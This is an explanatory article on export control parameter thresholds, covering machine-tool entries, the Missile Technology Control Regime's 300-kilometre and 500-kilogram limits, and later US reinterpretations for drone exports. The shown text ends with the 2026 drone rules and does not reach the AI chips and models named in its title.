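# Export control thresholds and how technological progress erodes them: missiles, supercomputers, GPS receivers, AI chips and AI models

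## What is a parameter threshold, and why do export control lists use them?

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, and who may receive them. They work mainly through export licences, which permit an exporter to send a particular product to a particular recipient abroad. Most products do not need a licence. Governments publish control lists describing the ones that do, and many of these descriptions depend on a number. For example, a lathe needs a licence if it can position its cutter to within a certain fraction of a thousandth of a millimetre, and a computer chip needs one if it can perform more than a certain number of operations per second. The measured property is called a parameter, and the value at which the rule begins to apply is called a threshold.

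Thresholds matter most for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In the seventeenth century, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius already distinguished goods useful only in war, goods useless in war, and goods useful in both war and peace, as Evans (2014) recounts in *Revising export control lists*. A list can control weapons by type, and a typical military entry covers ground vehicles "specially designed or modified for military use". Controlling lathes by type would be too broad, because every car factory has them. Governments are worried about the most capable lathes, so they use a numerical threshold to separate those from the rest.

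### Parameters, end uses and buyers

A control based on parameters applies to a product whoever buys it. Governments can also control exports by end use or by buyer. An end-use control depends on what the buyer intends to do with the goods, even if no list covers them. The best-practice texts of the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), the main export control body for conventional arms, recommend that states be able to require authorisation for unlisted goods in transit when they have reliable information that the goods will serve prohibited military or terrorist purposes. Officials call such a rule a "catch-all". A control by buyer depends on who the buyer is. According to The Brussels Times' *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026), the EU tightened its dual-use export rules in November 2026 for 15 Russian organisations with links to the country's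 military industry.

End-use controls require knowledge of intentions, which exporters and officials often lack. *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists among the weaknesses of the present system that use is harder to regulate than items. Lists of buyers go out of date when a buyer sets up a new company. Parameter controls appeal to governments in large part because they need neither intelligence about motives nor an up-to-date list of suspects. In practice governments mix the methods, sometimes within one entry. The US entry for shotguns, for example, uses both barrel length and whether the customer is a police force.

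### The regimes and the national lists

Governments seldom want to control an item alone, because a buyer refused by one supplier can go to another. So they coordinate through bodies called regimes.

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, coordinated Western restrictions on trade with the communist states from 1950 until 31 March 1994. It had 17 members and no founding treaty, and its staff of about thirty worked from an annex of the US embassy in Paris, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Later regimes used it as a template.

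The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in December 1995, is the successor to CoCom. Its 42 member states, including Russia, keep one common list of conventional arms and another of dual-use goods, and amend both by consensus.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement, formed in 1987 and now with 35 members, to limit exports of missiles, drones and the equipment to make them. There are also regimes for nuclear goods (the Nuclear Suppliers Group) and for chemical and biological goods (the Australia Group).

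The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is an agency of the US Commerce Department, not a regime. It runs American dual-use export controls and maintains the Commerce Control List. Before 2002 it was called the Bureau of Export Administration.

No regime can grant a licence or stop a shipment. Its members make political commitments, which bind exporters only once a government has written them into its own law. For example, Wassenaar members agreed a set of changes in December 2017, and the American rule implementing them took effect on 24 October 2018 (Federal Register, 2018). The same changes could take effect on different dates in other countries. The EU gathers the decisions of all the regimes into one annex that applies in every member state, while national authorities still issue the licences. The current version took effect on 20 November 2026, and National Law Review's *EU export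 control list update* (2026) attributes most of its amendments to regime decisions. Governments may add items to their own lists beyond what a regime has agreed, but Evans reports a general understanding that they may not drop any agreed items.

### One entry, clause by clause

Entry 2B001 of the American list covers machine tools. The wording below comes from *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, as it stood on 12 August 2026.

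The heading limits the entry to tools that remove or cut metals, ceramics or composites and that, according to the manufacturer's specifications, "can be equipped" for numerical control, meaning control by computer. A machine sold without a computer therefore still meets this last condition if one could be added.

Paragraph (a) covers turning machines, or lathes, which spin the workpiece against a cutter. A lathe is controlled if it meets two conditions. First, it must be able to coordinate at least two axes at the same time, which lets it cut a curved profile. Second, its "unidirectional positioning repeatability" must be 0.9 micrometres or less on at least one straight axis with a travel of under a metre, or 1.1 micrometres or less on one with a travel of a metre or more. (A human hair is about 70 micrometres thick.) Repeatability is the scatter in where the tool ends up when the machine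 sends it to the same point repeatedly from the same side, so a smaller figure is better.

Take an imaginary lathe with a repeatability of 1.0 micrometre. If its only axis with that figure travels 80 centimetres, paragraph (a) does not apply, though the maker must still look at two neighbouring entries, 2B201 and 2B991. If the axis travels 1.2 metres, paragraph (a) does apply. The precision is the same in both cases. The difference presumably reflects how much harder it is to hold a micrometre over a longer distance, and for large milling machines the allowance is much bigger:

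| Machine | Travel of the axis | Control applies at or below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lathe, two or more coordinated axes | under 1 m | 0.9 µm |
| Lathe, two or more coordinated axes | 1 m or more | 1.1 µm |
| Milling machine, five or more coordinated axes | under 1 m | 0.9 µm |
| Milling machine, five or more coordinated axes | 1 m to under 4 m | 1.4 µm |
| Milling machine, five or more coordinated axes | 4 m or more | 6.0 µm |

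Paragraph (a) exempts lathes for contact lenses, provided that their controllers accept only ophthalmic software and that the lathes do not hold the work by vacuum. Other notes exempt machines that can make only crankshafts, cutting tools, jewellery parts or dental prostheses. A contact-lens lathe may well be as precise as one that a weapons programme would want, so no threshold on this parameter could separate the two, and the drafters had to describe the exempt machines in words.

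Further notes specify how to measure the machines. Instead of testing every machine, a builder may pick five of a model, measure each straight axis by an international standard (ISO 230-2:2014) and use the average as the model's stated value. A machine somewhat better than the threshold can therefore be uncontrolled if its model's average is slightly worse than the threshold. The notes also tell builders to disregard measurement uncertainty. If an uncontrolled model comes within 0.7 micrometres of the threshold, its builder should reconfirm the figure every eighteen months. For short-axis lathes, this applies to uncontrolled models with values up to 1.6 micrometres. This looks like a precaution against models that start just outside the control and then improve.

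The entry gives three reasons for control, which are national security, nuclear non-proliferation (except for some smaller machines) and anti-terrorism. Each reason has a column in a chart of countries. The exporter needs a licence for the sale if any applicable column is marked for the destination country.

### What crossing a threshold can trigger

The 0.9 micrometres of entry 2B001 decide on a **licence requirement**, the duty to ask permission. Numbers in other entries do different work.

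Some thresholds decide whether an exporter can use a **licence exception**, a standing permission to export without applying for a licence in stated cases, such as low-value shipments. Under entry 2A001, which covers certain high-precision bearings, the low-value exception applies to shipments of up to $3,000. It does not apply to radial ball bearings of the finest tolerance class with a bore of 12 to 50 millimetres, an outer diameter of 25 to 100 and a width of 10 to 20, which the list controls for their use in missiles. The same dimensions also add a reason for control with its own column in the chart. In the shotgun entry, a barrel under 18 inches rules out an exception that otherwise covers exports to a group of favoured countries.

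Other numbers change the **review policy**, the standard officials use to judge an application. The MTCR places complete missiles and drones that can carry a 500-kilogram payload more than 300 kilometres in Category I, to which members apply what the regime calls the "greatest restraint". Systems with the range but not the payload fall into Category II, where members have more latitude. An exporter has to apply in either case, but a Category I application is more likely to be refused.

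A threshold's value alone does not show how strict a control is, because a government can relax the control without changing the threshold, either by adding an exception or by loosening its review of license applications.

### Why officials like numbers, and what the numbers leave out

The Wassenaar Arrangement has published criteria for choosing which dual-use items to control. An item should be a major or key element in making, using or improving military capabilities. Members should also weigh whether the item is available from countries outside the Arrangement, whether they can control its export effectively, whether another regime already covers it, and whether they can give it "a clear and objective specification". A threshold is the simplest way to meet the last criterion.

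A parameter threshold lets exporters classify their own goods. A lathe maker with a test report can settle in an afternoon whether paragraph (a) applies. A phrase like "specially designed for military use" requires a judgment about the designers' intent, and exporters more often have to write to the licensing office. Evans describes a general move towards "positive" lists, which define items by measurable criteria. The two main arguments Evans gives for them are that they are convenient for exporters and that they cover only the items that cause concern.

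Thresholds are of limited help to customs officers, who don't measure something as small as 0.9 micrometres at the dock. An officer can compare the shipment with its papers, and if someone doubts the maker's figure, a government laboratory can repeat the measurement later because the test method is public.

Numbers also help states to agree because their meaning does not change in translation. Evans gives two examples of wording that caused problems. The Russian version of the Wassenaar entry on unmanned aircraft also covered model aeroplanes, so the members had to add a note excluding them. An entry on parachutes used both "rangers", an American term, and "paratroopers", a British one, until a 2009 rewrite replaced them with "parachutists". By contrast, the machine-tool notes that the Council of the EU circulated in 2019 match the American ones almost word for word, including the 0.7 micrometres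 and the eighteen months.

Evans still objects to the word "objective". He argues that national experts bargain over definitions with both security and exports in mind, and that calling the result objective is a way of closing the debate. He is right about the choice of value, though not about the measurement. Two laboratories can agree that a lathe repeats to 0.9 micrometres, but physics doesn't determine whether the rule should begin at 0.9. Wassenaar's guidance for its list of especially sensitive items has no formula either, and members are to set threshold parameters case by case.

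The larger drawback is that the parameter does not measure the danger it stands in for. Entry 2B001 has a nuclear reason for control because someone might use a precise lathe to make parts for a bomb or for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Repeatability is only evidence of that possibility. A skilled shop can make such parts on a worse machine by cutting slowly, inspecting every part and throwing away the failures, and a firm with an excellent machine may make nothing but medical implants. Any value the drafters choose will therefore miss some dangerous machines and restrict some harmless uses. They can only hope that precision and danger go together often enough to make the licences worth the trouble.

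Precise entries also produce fewer license applications and need less interpretation than broad ones, but they have to be updated constantly as the technology changes. Evans adds that a very exact description can come close to a published blueprint. The people who best know the current state of the technology work for the companies that the threshold will restrict. The Commerce Department takes advice on parameters from a committee of industry and government experts, but CNAS notes that officials hesitate to share their plans early, partly for fear that firms will lobby against them or that buyers will find out and stockpile.

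Even a well-chosen threshold can lose its usefulness over time, a process known as erosion, in four ways. Technological progress makes better machines ordinary, until a value that once picked out the finest lathes covers those in any good workshop. Makers can design below the threshold, building a product whose controlled parameter falls just short of the value at which the rule applies. Foreign availability means that the buyer can get something comparable from a supplier outside the control, so a refusal loses the exporter a sale but has little effect on the buyer. Finally, a government can reinterpret the threshold, keeping the number but changing which products it counts as crossing it, or how strictly it treats those that do.

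## Why did the missile regime choose 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms?

The members of the Missile Technology Control Regime have kept the same two thresholds, a range of 300 kilometres and a payload of 500 kilograms, since 1987. That is an unusually long time for a technology threshold to last.

### The talks, 1982 to 1987

In the late 1970s, American officials began to worry about missiles in developing countries. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) lists the events that alarmed them. South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, India tested its SLV-3 space rocket in 1980, and a West German firm tested a rocket in Libya in 1981. The Soviet Union was also selling Scud-B missiles to Arab states, but the home-grown programmes depended on parts and know-how from a few industrial countries. In 1980,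 the US arms control agency warned that a buyer could collect missile technology "component by component" through normal commercial licences (Bowen, 1997, *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*).

On 30 November 1982, in a directive called NSDD-70, the Reagan administration told agencies to hinder the spread of nuclear-capable missiles, to control civilian rockets just as tightly, and to work with other supplier countries. According to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, formal talks began in 1983 among France, West Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada and Japan joined later, and all seven countries kept the talks secret.

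Much of what outsiders know comes from Richard Speier, who worked on the negotiations for the Pentagon. *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier, 1995) is his first-hand history, and in its foreword a former State Department official warns of Speier's "dislike of the State Department". The same caution applies to a shorter chapter that Speier later wrote for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP).

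According to that chapter, the State Department wanted an agreement and opened with a draft under which governments would decide every export case by case. The Pentagon replied with a short list of items that nobody should export at all, and defined the missiles in question as unmanned systems, whatever their purpose, that can deliver 500 kilograms to a range of 300 kilometres. Within months the seven governments accepted this list as the focus of the regime.

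The numbers came from one department of one government, and Speier records no dispute over them. The State Department and the Pentagon disagreed about how to treat exports of missiles that crossed the threshold. The State Department thought other countries would never accept an embargo, and the Pentagon thought anything less was worthless. The other governments waited through most of 1984 while they argued. The seven governments reached an interim agreement in 1985, and in 1986 they settled on a total ban on exporting factories that make such missiles and a "strong presumption to deny" exports of the missiles themselves.

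Space rockets caused a separate dispute. A rocket that puts a satellite into orbit becomes a long-range missile if its owner changes the payload and the guidance instructions, but some partners did not want to restrict peaceful space programmes. It took them a year and a half to accept that there was no technical way to distinguish space rockets from missiles. The seven governments announced the regime on 16 April 1987.

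The regime's founders left out piloted aircraft, although many can carry 500 kilograms much further than 300 kilometres. According to Bowen, an American official explained at the time that missiles offered more speed and surprise, and that governments had no feasible way to impose similar controls on an aircraft trade worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

### What the two figures stand for

The official reason for choosing 500 kilograms is that it is the mass of "a relatively unsophisticated nuclear weapon", according to Speier, quoted by Spector (2018) in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*. According to the same passage, 300 kilometres is the strategic distance in the most compact regions where the negotiators thought nuclear war likely. Bowen takes these regions to be mainly in the Middle East.

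Canada, another founding member, also explained the limits in a government release that Ozga cites. It attributed the payload limit to the relatively heavy and crude weapons that new nuclear states would probably build first, and linked the range limit to distances in most of the regions where someone might use a nuclear missile. It also called 300 kilometres a "convenient, workable, and achievable" basis for international controls. This suggests that 250 or 350 kilometres might have served as well, and that the negotiators also wanted a limit that seven exporting countries would accept.

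Speier and the Canadian release are the public sources closest to the negotiators. Other accounts mostly repeat them. Bowen quotes wording so close to Speier's that the two probably share an origin, and Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* gives both reasons without citing a source.

The versions also differ on whether 300 kilometres is the distance in the *most compact* regions or in *most* regions. In the first case, the threshold catches nearly every missile of strategic use, but in the second, shorter missiles may still be enough in the smallest regions. Seoul gives some reason to doubt that the threshold catches nearly all of them, since it lies about 50 kilometres from North Korea, well within reach of missiles far below the threshold. OTA, the former technology assessment office of the US Congress, noted that strategic targets in some regional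 conflicts lie only a few hundred kilometres from a border.

The payload figure, by contrast, was cautious. Britain's first small nuclear weapon, in the late 1950s, weighed about 900 kilograms, and France's first light warhead, tested in 1962, weighed about 1,500. A new nuclear state with similar skills would need a missile that could carry well over 500 kilograms, so the negotiators' choice allowed for a newcomer that could build considerably lighter warheads.

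### Two categories, two review policies

**Category I** covers complete systems that meet both values, their main parts (such as stages, engines and guidance sets), and the facilities to make them. Under the strong presumption of denial, officials refuse by default and approve a sale only rarely, after the buyer's government has given binding assurances about how the item will be used. The members agreed not to approve any transfers of production facilities.

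**Category II** contains materials, components and equipment, many with civilian uses, which governments judge case by case. Complete systems with the range but not the payload joined it only in 1993. Three imaginary missiles show how the values work today:

| Payload | Greatest range with that payload | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 kg | 400 km | Category I, strong presumption of denial |
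| 200 kg | 400 km | Category II, case by case |
| 200 kg | 150 km | In neither entry for complete systems, unless the exporter's government suspects a use with weapons of mass destruction |

The effect of a presumption of denial is hard to see in licensing statistics. In the 2000 financial year, American officials received 942 applications under their missile technology controls and refused only 46, according to the Department of Commerce's *Missile Technology* (2001). It says refusals were few because exporters ask informally first and drop sales they expect to be refused.

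### Trading payload for range

A missile flies further with a lighter warhead, so a seller who could choose the warhead weight used to state its range could also choose its control category.

The regime's annex defines range as the greatest distance that the system can travel with full tanks, on the best trajectory and in still air, so restricting how the owner operates a missile does not reduce its range. Payload is everything the system carries or delivers that it does not need for flight. Members must also consider that a missile can trade payload for range. A missile that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres therefore belongs in Category I, even if it is advertised with a heavier warhead and a shorter range.

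The size of the effect follows from the rocket equation. The speed a rocket gains equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its full weight to its empty weight. Take an imaginary missile with four tonnes of propellant, one tonne of tanks and engine, a one-tonne warhead and an exhaust speed of 2.2 kilometres per second. It weighs six tonnes with propellant and two without, so it gains 2.2 × ln(3), or 2.42 kilometres per second. If gravity and air resistance take away 0.76, the missile is left with 1.66 kilometres per second. A simple formula for range (speed squared divided by the acceleration of gravity) then gives about 280 kilometres.

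With a warhead of half a tonne, the missile weighs 5.5 tonnes full and 1.5 empty. The same steps give a speed of 2.10 kilometres per second:

| Warhead | Approximate range |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 kg | 280 km |
| 900 kg | 306 km |
| 750 kg | 352 km |
| 500 kg | 449 km |

The figures are rough because the calculation ignores the curve of the Earth and assumes the same losses each time. They still show that a seller could truthfully advertise this missile's range as 280 kilometres, and that the buyer could exceed 300 by making the warhead a tenth lighter.

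The United States and China disagreed over whether the M-11, a Chinese missile with a range of 280 kilometres, exceeded the threshold. Bowen recounts that American officials thought it did, because it could carry a lighter warhead, still weighing more than 500 kilograms, further than 300 kilometres. The United States imposed sanctions on Chinese organisations for sending M-11 technology to Pakistan, and lifted them as part of a bargain in which China promised in 1992 to observe the regime's guidelines.

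Iraq had already traded payload for range by turning the Scud-B into the Al Hussein, which it fired at Tehran in 1988 and at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991. By most estimates, Iraqi engineers cut the warhead from roughly a tonne to half a tonne or less and roughly doubled the range to about 600 kilometres. That is more than the table gives for a lighter warhead alone, because they also lengthened the tanks to carry more propellant. A Nautilus Institute paper reports that the changes made the missile aerodynamically unstable, but finds no evidence that this kept it from reaching its intended range.

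### The change of 1992 and 1993

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspections showed that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for several kinds of missile. The reasoning behind the 500-kilogram threshold did not apply to these warheads, because a chemical or biological payload can weigh far less than a crude nuclear bomb and still do great harm. According to the Nautilus Institute paper, designers can also shape such a payload to fit a thin missile without much difficulty, whereas a nuclear warhead may be too wide.

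In the summer of 1992 the members agreed to extend the regime to all weapons of mass destruction, with effect from January 1993. They rewrote the purpose of the guidelines and extended the presumption of denial to missiles of any range and payload if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends to use them to deliver such weapons. They also added a Category II entry for complete systems with a range of at least 300 kilometres, whatever their payload. Missiles with that range therefore need a licence at any payload, and the payload now determines how strictly officials review the application.

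Lowering the 500-kilogram limit enough to catch chemical warheads would also have covered the small battlefield rockets that, as Ozga observes, members regularly sold to outsiders. The members chose instead to judge intentions, and so gave up the main convenience of a threshold. The Arms Control Association describes judging intentions as harder and more subjective than denying a specific capability.

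This is the weakness of deriving a threshold from one kind of weapon. Five hundred kilograms was a fair proxy for the weight of a country's first nuclear warhead in 1987 and still was in 1993, but by then the members were also worried about other kinds of weapon, which the threshold had not been based on.

### Missiles just below the threshold

Several missiles on the market have had ranges slightly under 300 kilometres, but their makers did not necessarily design them to stay below the threshold. The Soviet Scud-B, which Bowen lists at 280 kilometres, was in service long before the regime existed. China developed the M-11 for export during the 1980s, and the regime's parameters became public only in 1987.

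Russia's Iskander-E is a clearer case. Its makers advertise this export missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms, just under both limits, while outside analysts credit the version in Russian service with a range of up to about 500 kilometres. Given the narrow margins and the longer range of the Russian version, the makers almost certainly chose the export specification to fit the regime. Since its range is below 300 kilometres, the Iskander-E also avoids the Category II entry for complete systems.

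The BrahMos, a cruise missile that India and Russia developed together, shows the influence of the range threshold alone. Its makers advertised a range of 290 kilometres with a warhead of 200 to 300 kilograms. With so light a warhead, it might have stayed out of Category I even at a longer range. But a range of 300 kilometres would have put it in Category II and drawn attention to Russia's help, because Russia had belonged to the regime since 1995 and India was still outside it.

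India applied for membership in 2015. Italy blocked the application that October, and the members admitted India in June 2016. In March 2017 India tested a BrahMos to a reported 450 kilometres. The regime's rules cover transfers and had never forbidden any country to build such a missile for itself. But membership made transfers between Russia and India politically easier, which seems to have been enough to allow the longer range. The speed of the change suggests that policy, more than engineering, had kept the earlier range to 290 kilometres.

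Governments have used the same figures in agreements outside the export rules. In 1979 South Korea agreed with the United States to keep the range of its missiles under 180 kilometres. The United States accepted ranges of up to 300 kilometres to bring South Korea into the regime in 2001, and 800 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload in 2012. In these agreements the threshold was the maximum allowed, and a government could negotiate to raise it.

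### Did the physics of warheads keep the threshold alive?

One explanation for why the two values have lasted so long is that the facts behind them have barely changed. A state building its first bomb still needs a certain mass of uranium or plutonium, and explosives or a gun to bring it together. The distances between hostile capitals are fixed. The threshold describes what is enough to do harm. Unlike a threshold meant to pick out the finest lathes, it does not depend on how good the best products are, so nobody had to raise 300 kilometres because American missiles had improved.

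This argument has considerable merit, but it holds only for countries new to nuclear weapons. The W80, an American cruise missile warhead, weighs about 130 kilograms, so a country with comparable skill could put a nuclear weapon on a missile that cannot carry 500 kilograms. The United States needed decades of testing to develop such warheads. A new nuclear state could hardly repeat that testing unnoticed, but a borrowed design or better simulation would shorten the process. India, Pakistan and Iran, and possibly Israel, have cruise missiles with ranges beyond 300 kilometres, though Spector could not confirm whether these can carry 500 kilograms.

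Accuracy has changed more than warhead mass. A missile that lands within a few metres of its target can destroy a bridge or a command post with a conventional explosive, where planners might once have wanted a nuclear one. The range and payload thresholds do not account for this. The annex does control guidance sets by accuracy, but it covers those with an error of about 10 kilometres or less over a 300-kilometre flight, a threshold that makes sense only for nuclear warheads. An accurate Iskander-E can therefore be a far more useful weapon than a 1987 Scud and still fall in a less restricted category.

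The regime's most serious losses had little to do with where it set its thresholds. Bowen found that by January 1993 North Korea was the only country still willing to export complete missiles in violation of the regime, and it kept supplying Scuds and production technology to Iran and Syria. Spector counts the growth of missile forces in Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and pre-membership India as the regime's worst setback. These programmes all expanded outside the regime, and a lower threshold would not have stopped them because their suppliers were not bound by any threshold. This foreign availability eroded the control even though the thresholds remained sound.

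Some programmes did end, however. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned the Condor II, a missile with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 kilometres, and South Africa and Taiwan gave up rockets of their own. Spector cautions that outside events, including the Soviet collapse and changes of government, contributed to nearly all such successes. Still, the threshold gave diplomats something definite to ask for. Washington required most non-nuclear states to give up missiles above the threshold before they could join the regime, though it let Ukraine keep its Scuds in 1998.

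These uses may also explain why the threshold has lasted so long. The members, Russia among them, can change the annex only by consensus. The UN Security Council uses the annex to define what countries may not send to North Korea, and a 1990 American law ties sanctions to it. A value that so many other arrangements rely on is hard to change even if it has become a poor fit, so its survival is weak evidence that it still measures the right thing.

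The threshold fits drones worst. The 1987 negotiators did not foresee that large surveillance and attack drones could meet both values while posing little danger as nuclear delivery systems. Christopher Ford, a State Department official, argued in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (New Paradigms Forum, 2020) that the 1980s benchmark "has not fared well" for this reason. The United States responded in 2020, and again in 2025, by reinterpreting how the threshold applies to drones, without changing the 300 kilometres or 500 kilograms.

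## How did the United States loosen the missile threshold for drones without changing the numbers?

Three American decisions between 2020 and 2025 moved export requests for large drones from near-automatic refusal to the kind of review that fighter aircraft get. They changed only how American officials treat drones that exceed the missile threshold.

### Why a surveillance drone counts as a missile

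The MQ-9 Reaper, made by the American company General Atomics, is a propeller-driven drone that takes off from a runway, circles for up to a day and lands again. The Global Hawk, from Northrop Grumman, is a jet-powered surveillance drone that flies higher and much further. The US Air Force's published figures, rounded here, put both far above the threshold:

| | Range | Payload | Cruising speed |
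| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Category I threshold | 300 km | 500 kg | none |
| MQ-9 Reaper | 1,850 km | 1,700 kg | 370 km/h |
| Global Hawk | 22,800 km | 1,360 kg | 570 km/h |

Drones were put in Category I deliberately. Spector points out that the original guidelines already named target drones and reconnaissance drones alongside cruise missiles. The definitions also apply whether or not the aircraft is meant to return. The annex defines a drone's range as the one-way distance it can cover on its most economical flight, and it counts cameras and radars as payload along with bombs. A drone that carries half a tonne of sensors and returns to base every evening is therefore treated the same as a cruise missile with a half-tonne warhead. This made some sense as a precaution, because an owner could arm the drone and fly it one way.

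Few drones of this size existed in 1987, so the rule had little effect. By the 2010s they were ordinary military equipment, and the presumption of denial had effectively blocked most foreign sales of the MQ-9 and the Global Hawk, according to Mehta and Insinna's *Trump admin officially makes it easier to export military drones* (2020). The presumption allowed rare exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) lists France, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom, all members of the regime, as buyers of American Category I drones.

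### Trident and Black Shaheen

Members had read the regime's rules flexibly long before drones became a problem. The United States supplies Britain with Trident, a submarine-launched ballistic missile that can carry more than two tonnes over 7,000 kilometres. It is designed to deliver nuclear warheads, so on paper it is the kind of missile members should be least willing to export. The two governments agreed the transfer in 1982, and the first British submarine to carry Trident went on patrol in 1994, seven years after the regime began. The founding governments reportedly had an understanding that the regime would not obstruct transfers between NATO allies. The published guidelines contain no such exemption, so an outsider reading them would misunderstand how members treated one another.

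In the second case, Britain and France agreed in 1998 to sell the United Arab Emirates the Black Shaheen, an export version of the cruise missile that the British call Storm Shadow. The United States openly objected that it belonged in Category I, but the sellers went ahead and maintained that the sale was consistent with their commitments. Part of the difficulty was how to measure range. A jet engine burns less fuel in thin air, so a cruise missile flies further at high altitude than close to the ground, and a maker can report a shorter range by quoting the low-altitude distance. In the early 2000s the members tightened the annex's definitions of range and payload, so it now refers to the most fuel-efficient flight.

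That fixed the measurement but not the other weakness the sale exposed. Each government decides for itself whether to approve an export, and no member can veto another's decision. The United States itself complained about this in 1998.

### The attempt to amend the rules, 2017 to 2019

The United States first tried to change the regime's text. It submitted a white paper to the members' annual meeting in 2017 and a formal proposal to their technical experts in March 2018. The proposal would have given Category II treatment to drones with a maximum speed below 800 kilometres per hour, except cruise missiles. It needed a method for determining a drone's speed and a definition of a cruise missile, both of which the annex lacked.

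Speed was meant to separate aircraft from weapons. The Reaper and the Global Hawk fly well below 800 kilometres per hour, while the American Tomahawk cruise missile flies at roughly 880. A slow aircraft is also easier to shoot down, so it is a poor way for a country with only a few nuclear warheads to deliver them.

Members of the regime discussed the idea at five meetings of technical experts, two meetings of points of contact and two full plenaries, according to a paper on New Paradigms Forum by Christopher Ford, the State Department official who led the effort. American officials revised it several times and presented a new version in Auckland in October 2019, but the members still did not reach consensus. Ford writes that many partners supported the change and blames "foot-dragging by some". He also remarks that a single country, such as "a bellicose geopolitical revisionist", can block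 a reform indefinitely. This looks like a reference to Russia, but he does not name the opponents or give their reasons, and his account comes from the side that lost.

### The 2020 decision

On 24 July 2020 the United States adopted much the same policy on its own. State Department spokesperson Morgan Ortagus (2020) announced in *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy* that the government would use its "national discretion" to treat a selected group of Category I drones with a maximum airspeed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II. The group included the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*.

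For drones that the Commerce Department licenses, "Treat as Category II" changed only how officials review export applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) added one note to the regulations' section on missile technology. Under that note, applications for drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres but fly slower than 800 kilometres per hour "will not be subject to a policy of denial". Officials instead examine each case for links to weapons of mass destruction, for military uses contrary to American security, and for the risk that the buyer will divert the drone to either. The same review applies to parts and technology for such drones, including foreign-made ones. Exporters still have to apply, and the drones keep their old classification, as the bureau's *UAV Policy FAQs* confirm.

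So only the review policy changed, while the regime's text, the drone's category and the licence requirement stayed the same. The bureau expected about twenty more applications a year, since few American civil drones are that large. Military drones, which the State Department licenses, were the more important part of the market.

The American rule is also looser in one respect than the proposal the members had rejected, because its note has no separate exclusion for cruise missiles. The bureau said it would keep particular restraint on them, and nearly all of them fly too fast to qualify, but one slower than 800 kilometres per hour would fit the wording. This matters little in practice because the State Department handles exports of military missiles.

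Ford defends the decision by arguing that a presumption of denial nobody could overcome would be a ban, and the guidelines ban only the transfer of production facilities. He compares it with the presumption of innocence, which courts overcome with evidence every day. The guidelines do leave each decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. But courts overcome the presumption of innocence one defendant at a time, whereas the 2020 policy overcame the presumption of denial in advance for every drone below a certain speed, although under the guidelines, Category I transfers are supposed to be rare. The wording of the guidelines probably permits this, but it is hard to reconcile with their purpose.

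### The two decisions of 2025

The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy, which selected products by their speed, and added one that selected buyers by their reliability. In a memorandum signed on 3 January 2025, President Biden told agencies to review certain Category I exports more flexibly, case by case, for partners with strong export controls. The change covered military missiles and space rockets as well as drones, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025). The memorandum kept a general policy against helping countries outside the regime to develop or acquire Category I military missiles.

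The memorandum also ruled out transfers of "complete production facilities" that could make a Category I system independently. That wording seems to allow the transfer of a plant that makes only some of the parts. But the Arms Control Association's *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, a critical analysis, reads the memorandum as reaffirming the regime's one absolute ban.

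On 15 September 2025 the Trump administration announced the third change, under which the State Department would review drone exports "similar to how it reviews requests to export manned fighter aircraft" (Kuramitsu 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). Officials judge fighter requests case by case under the general American policy on arms sales, which treats proliferation as one factor among several. The founders of the regime had excluded piloted aircraft, so reviewing drones like fighters takes away most of the force of the missile rules.

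The public description of the new approach includes no speed condition. This probably matters most for the jet-powered combat drones that companies are building to fly alongside crewed fighters, since many of these drones exceed 800 kilometres per hour. Al-Monitor's *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) lists Kratos and Anduril, which are developing such aircraft, among the makers that benefit.

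| Date | Products | Buyers | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2020 | Category I drones below 800 km/h | any, after review | presumption of denial replaced by case-by-case review |
| January 2025 | certain Category I missiles, drones and space rockets | selected partners | more flexible case-by-case review |
| September 2025 | military drones, with no published speed condition | any, after review | review on the model of fighter aircraft |

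In none of these steps did the regime's members amend the guidelines or the annex.

### What followed in 2026

In 2026 the Commerce Department changed a threshold for civil drones, though not one of the regime's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) eased controls on certain civil drones in January. A final rule on 13 August then raised, from 30 minutes to 3 hours, the flight time at which stricter national security controls apply to civil drones, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*. A drone with an endurance under 3 hours and a range under 300 kilometres can now go to most countries without a licence, unless it carries certain sensitive cameras, lasers or navigation equipment.

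The rule also uses the old missile figures to decide which drones can qualify for a licence exception for a group of favoured countries. Drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more can now qualify, but only if they cannot carry 500 kilograms that far. Washington raised the half-hour threshold because drones above it had become easy to buy anywhere, but it kept the missile threshold and let officials apply it less strictly.

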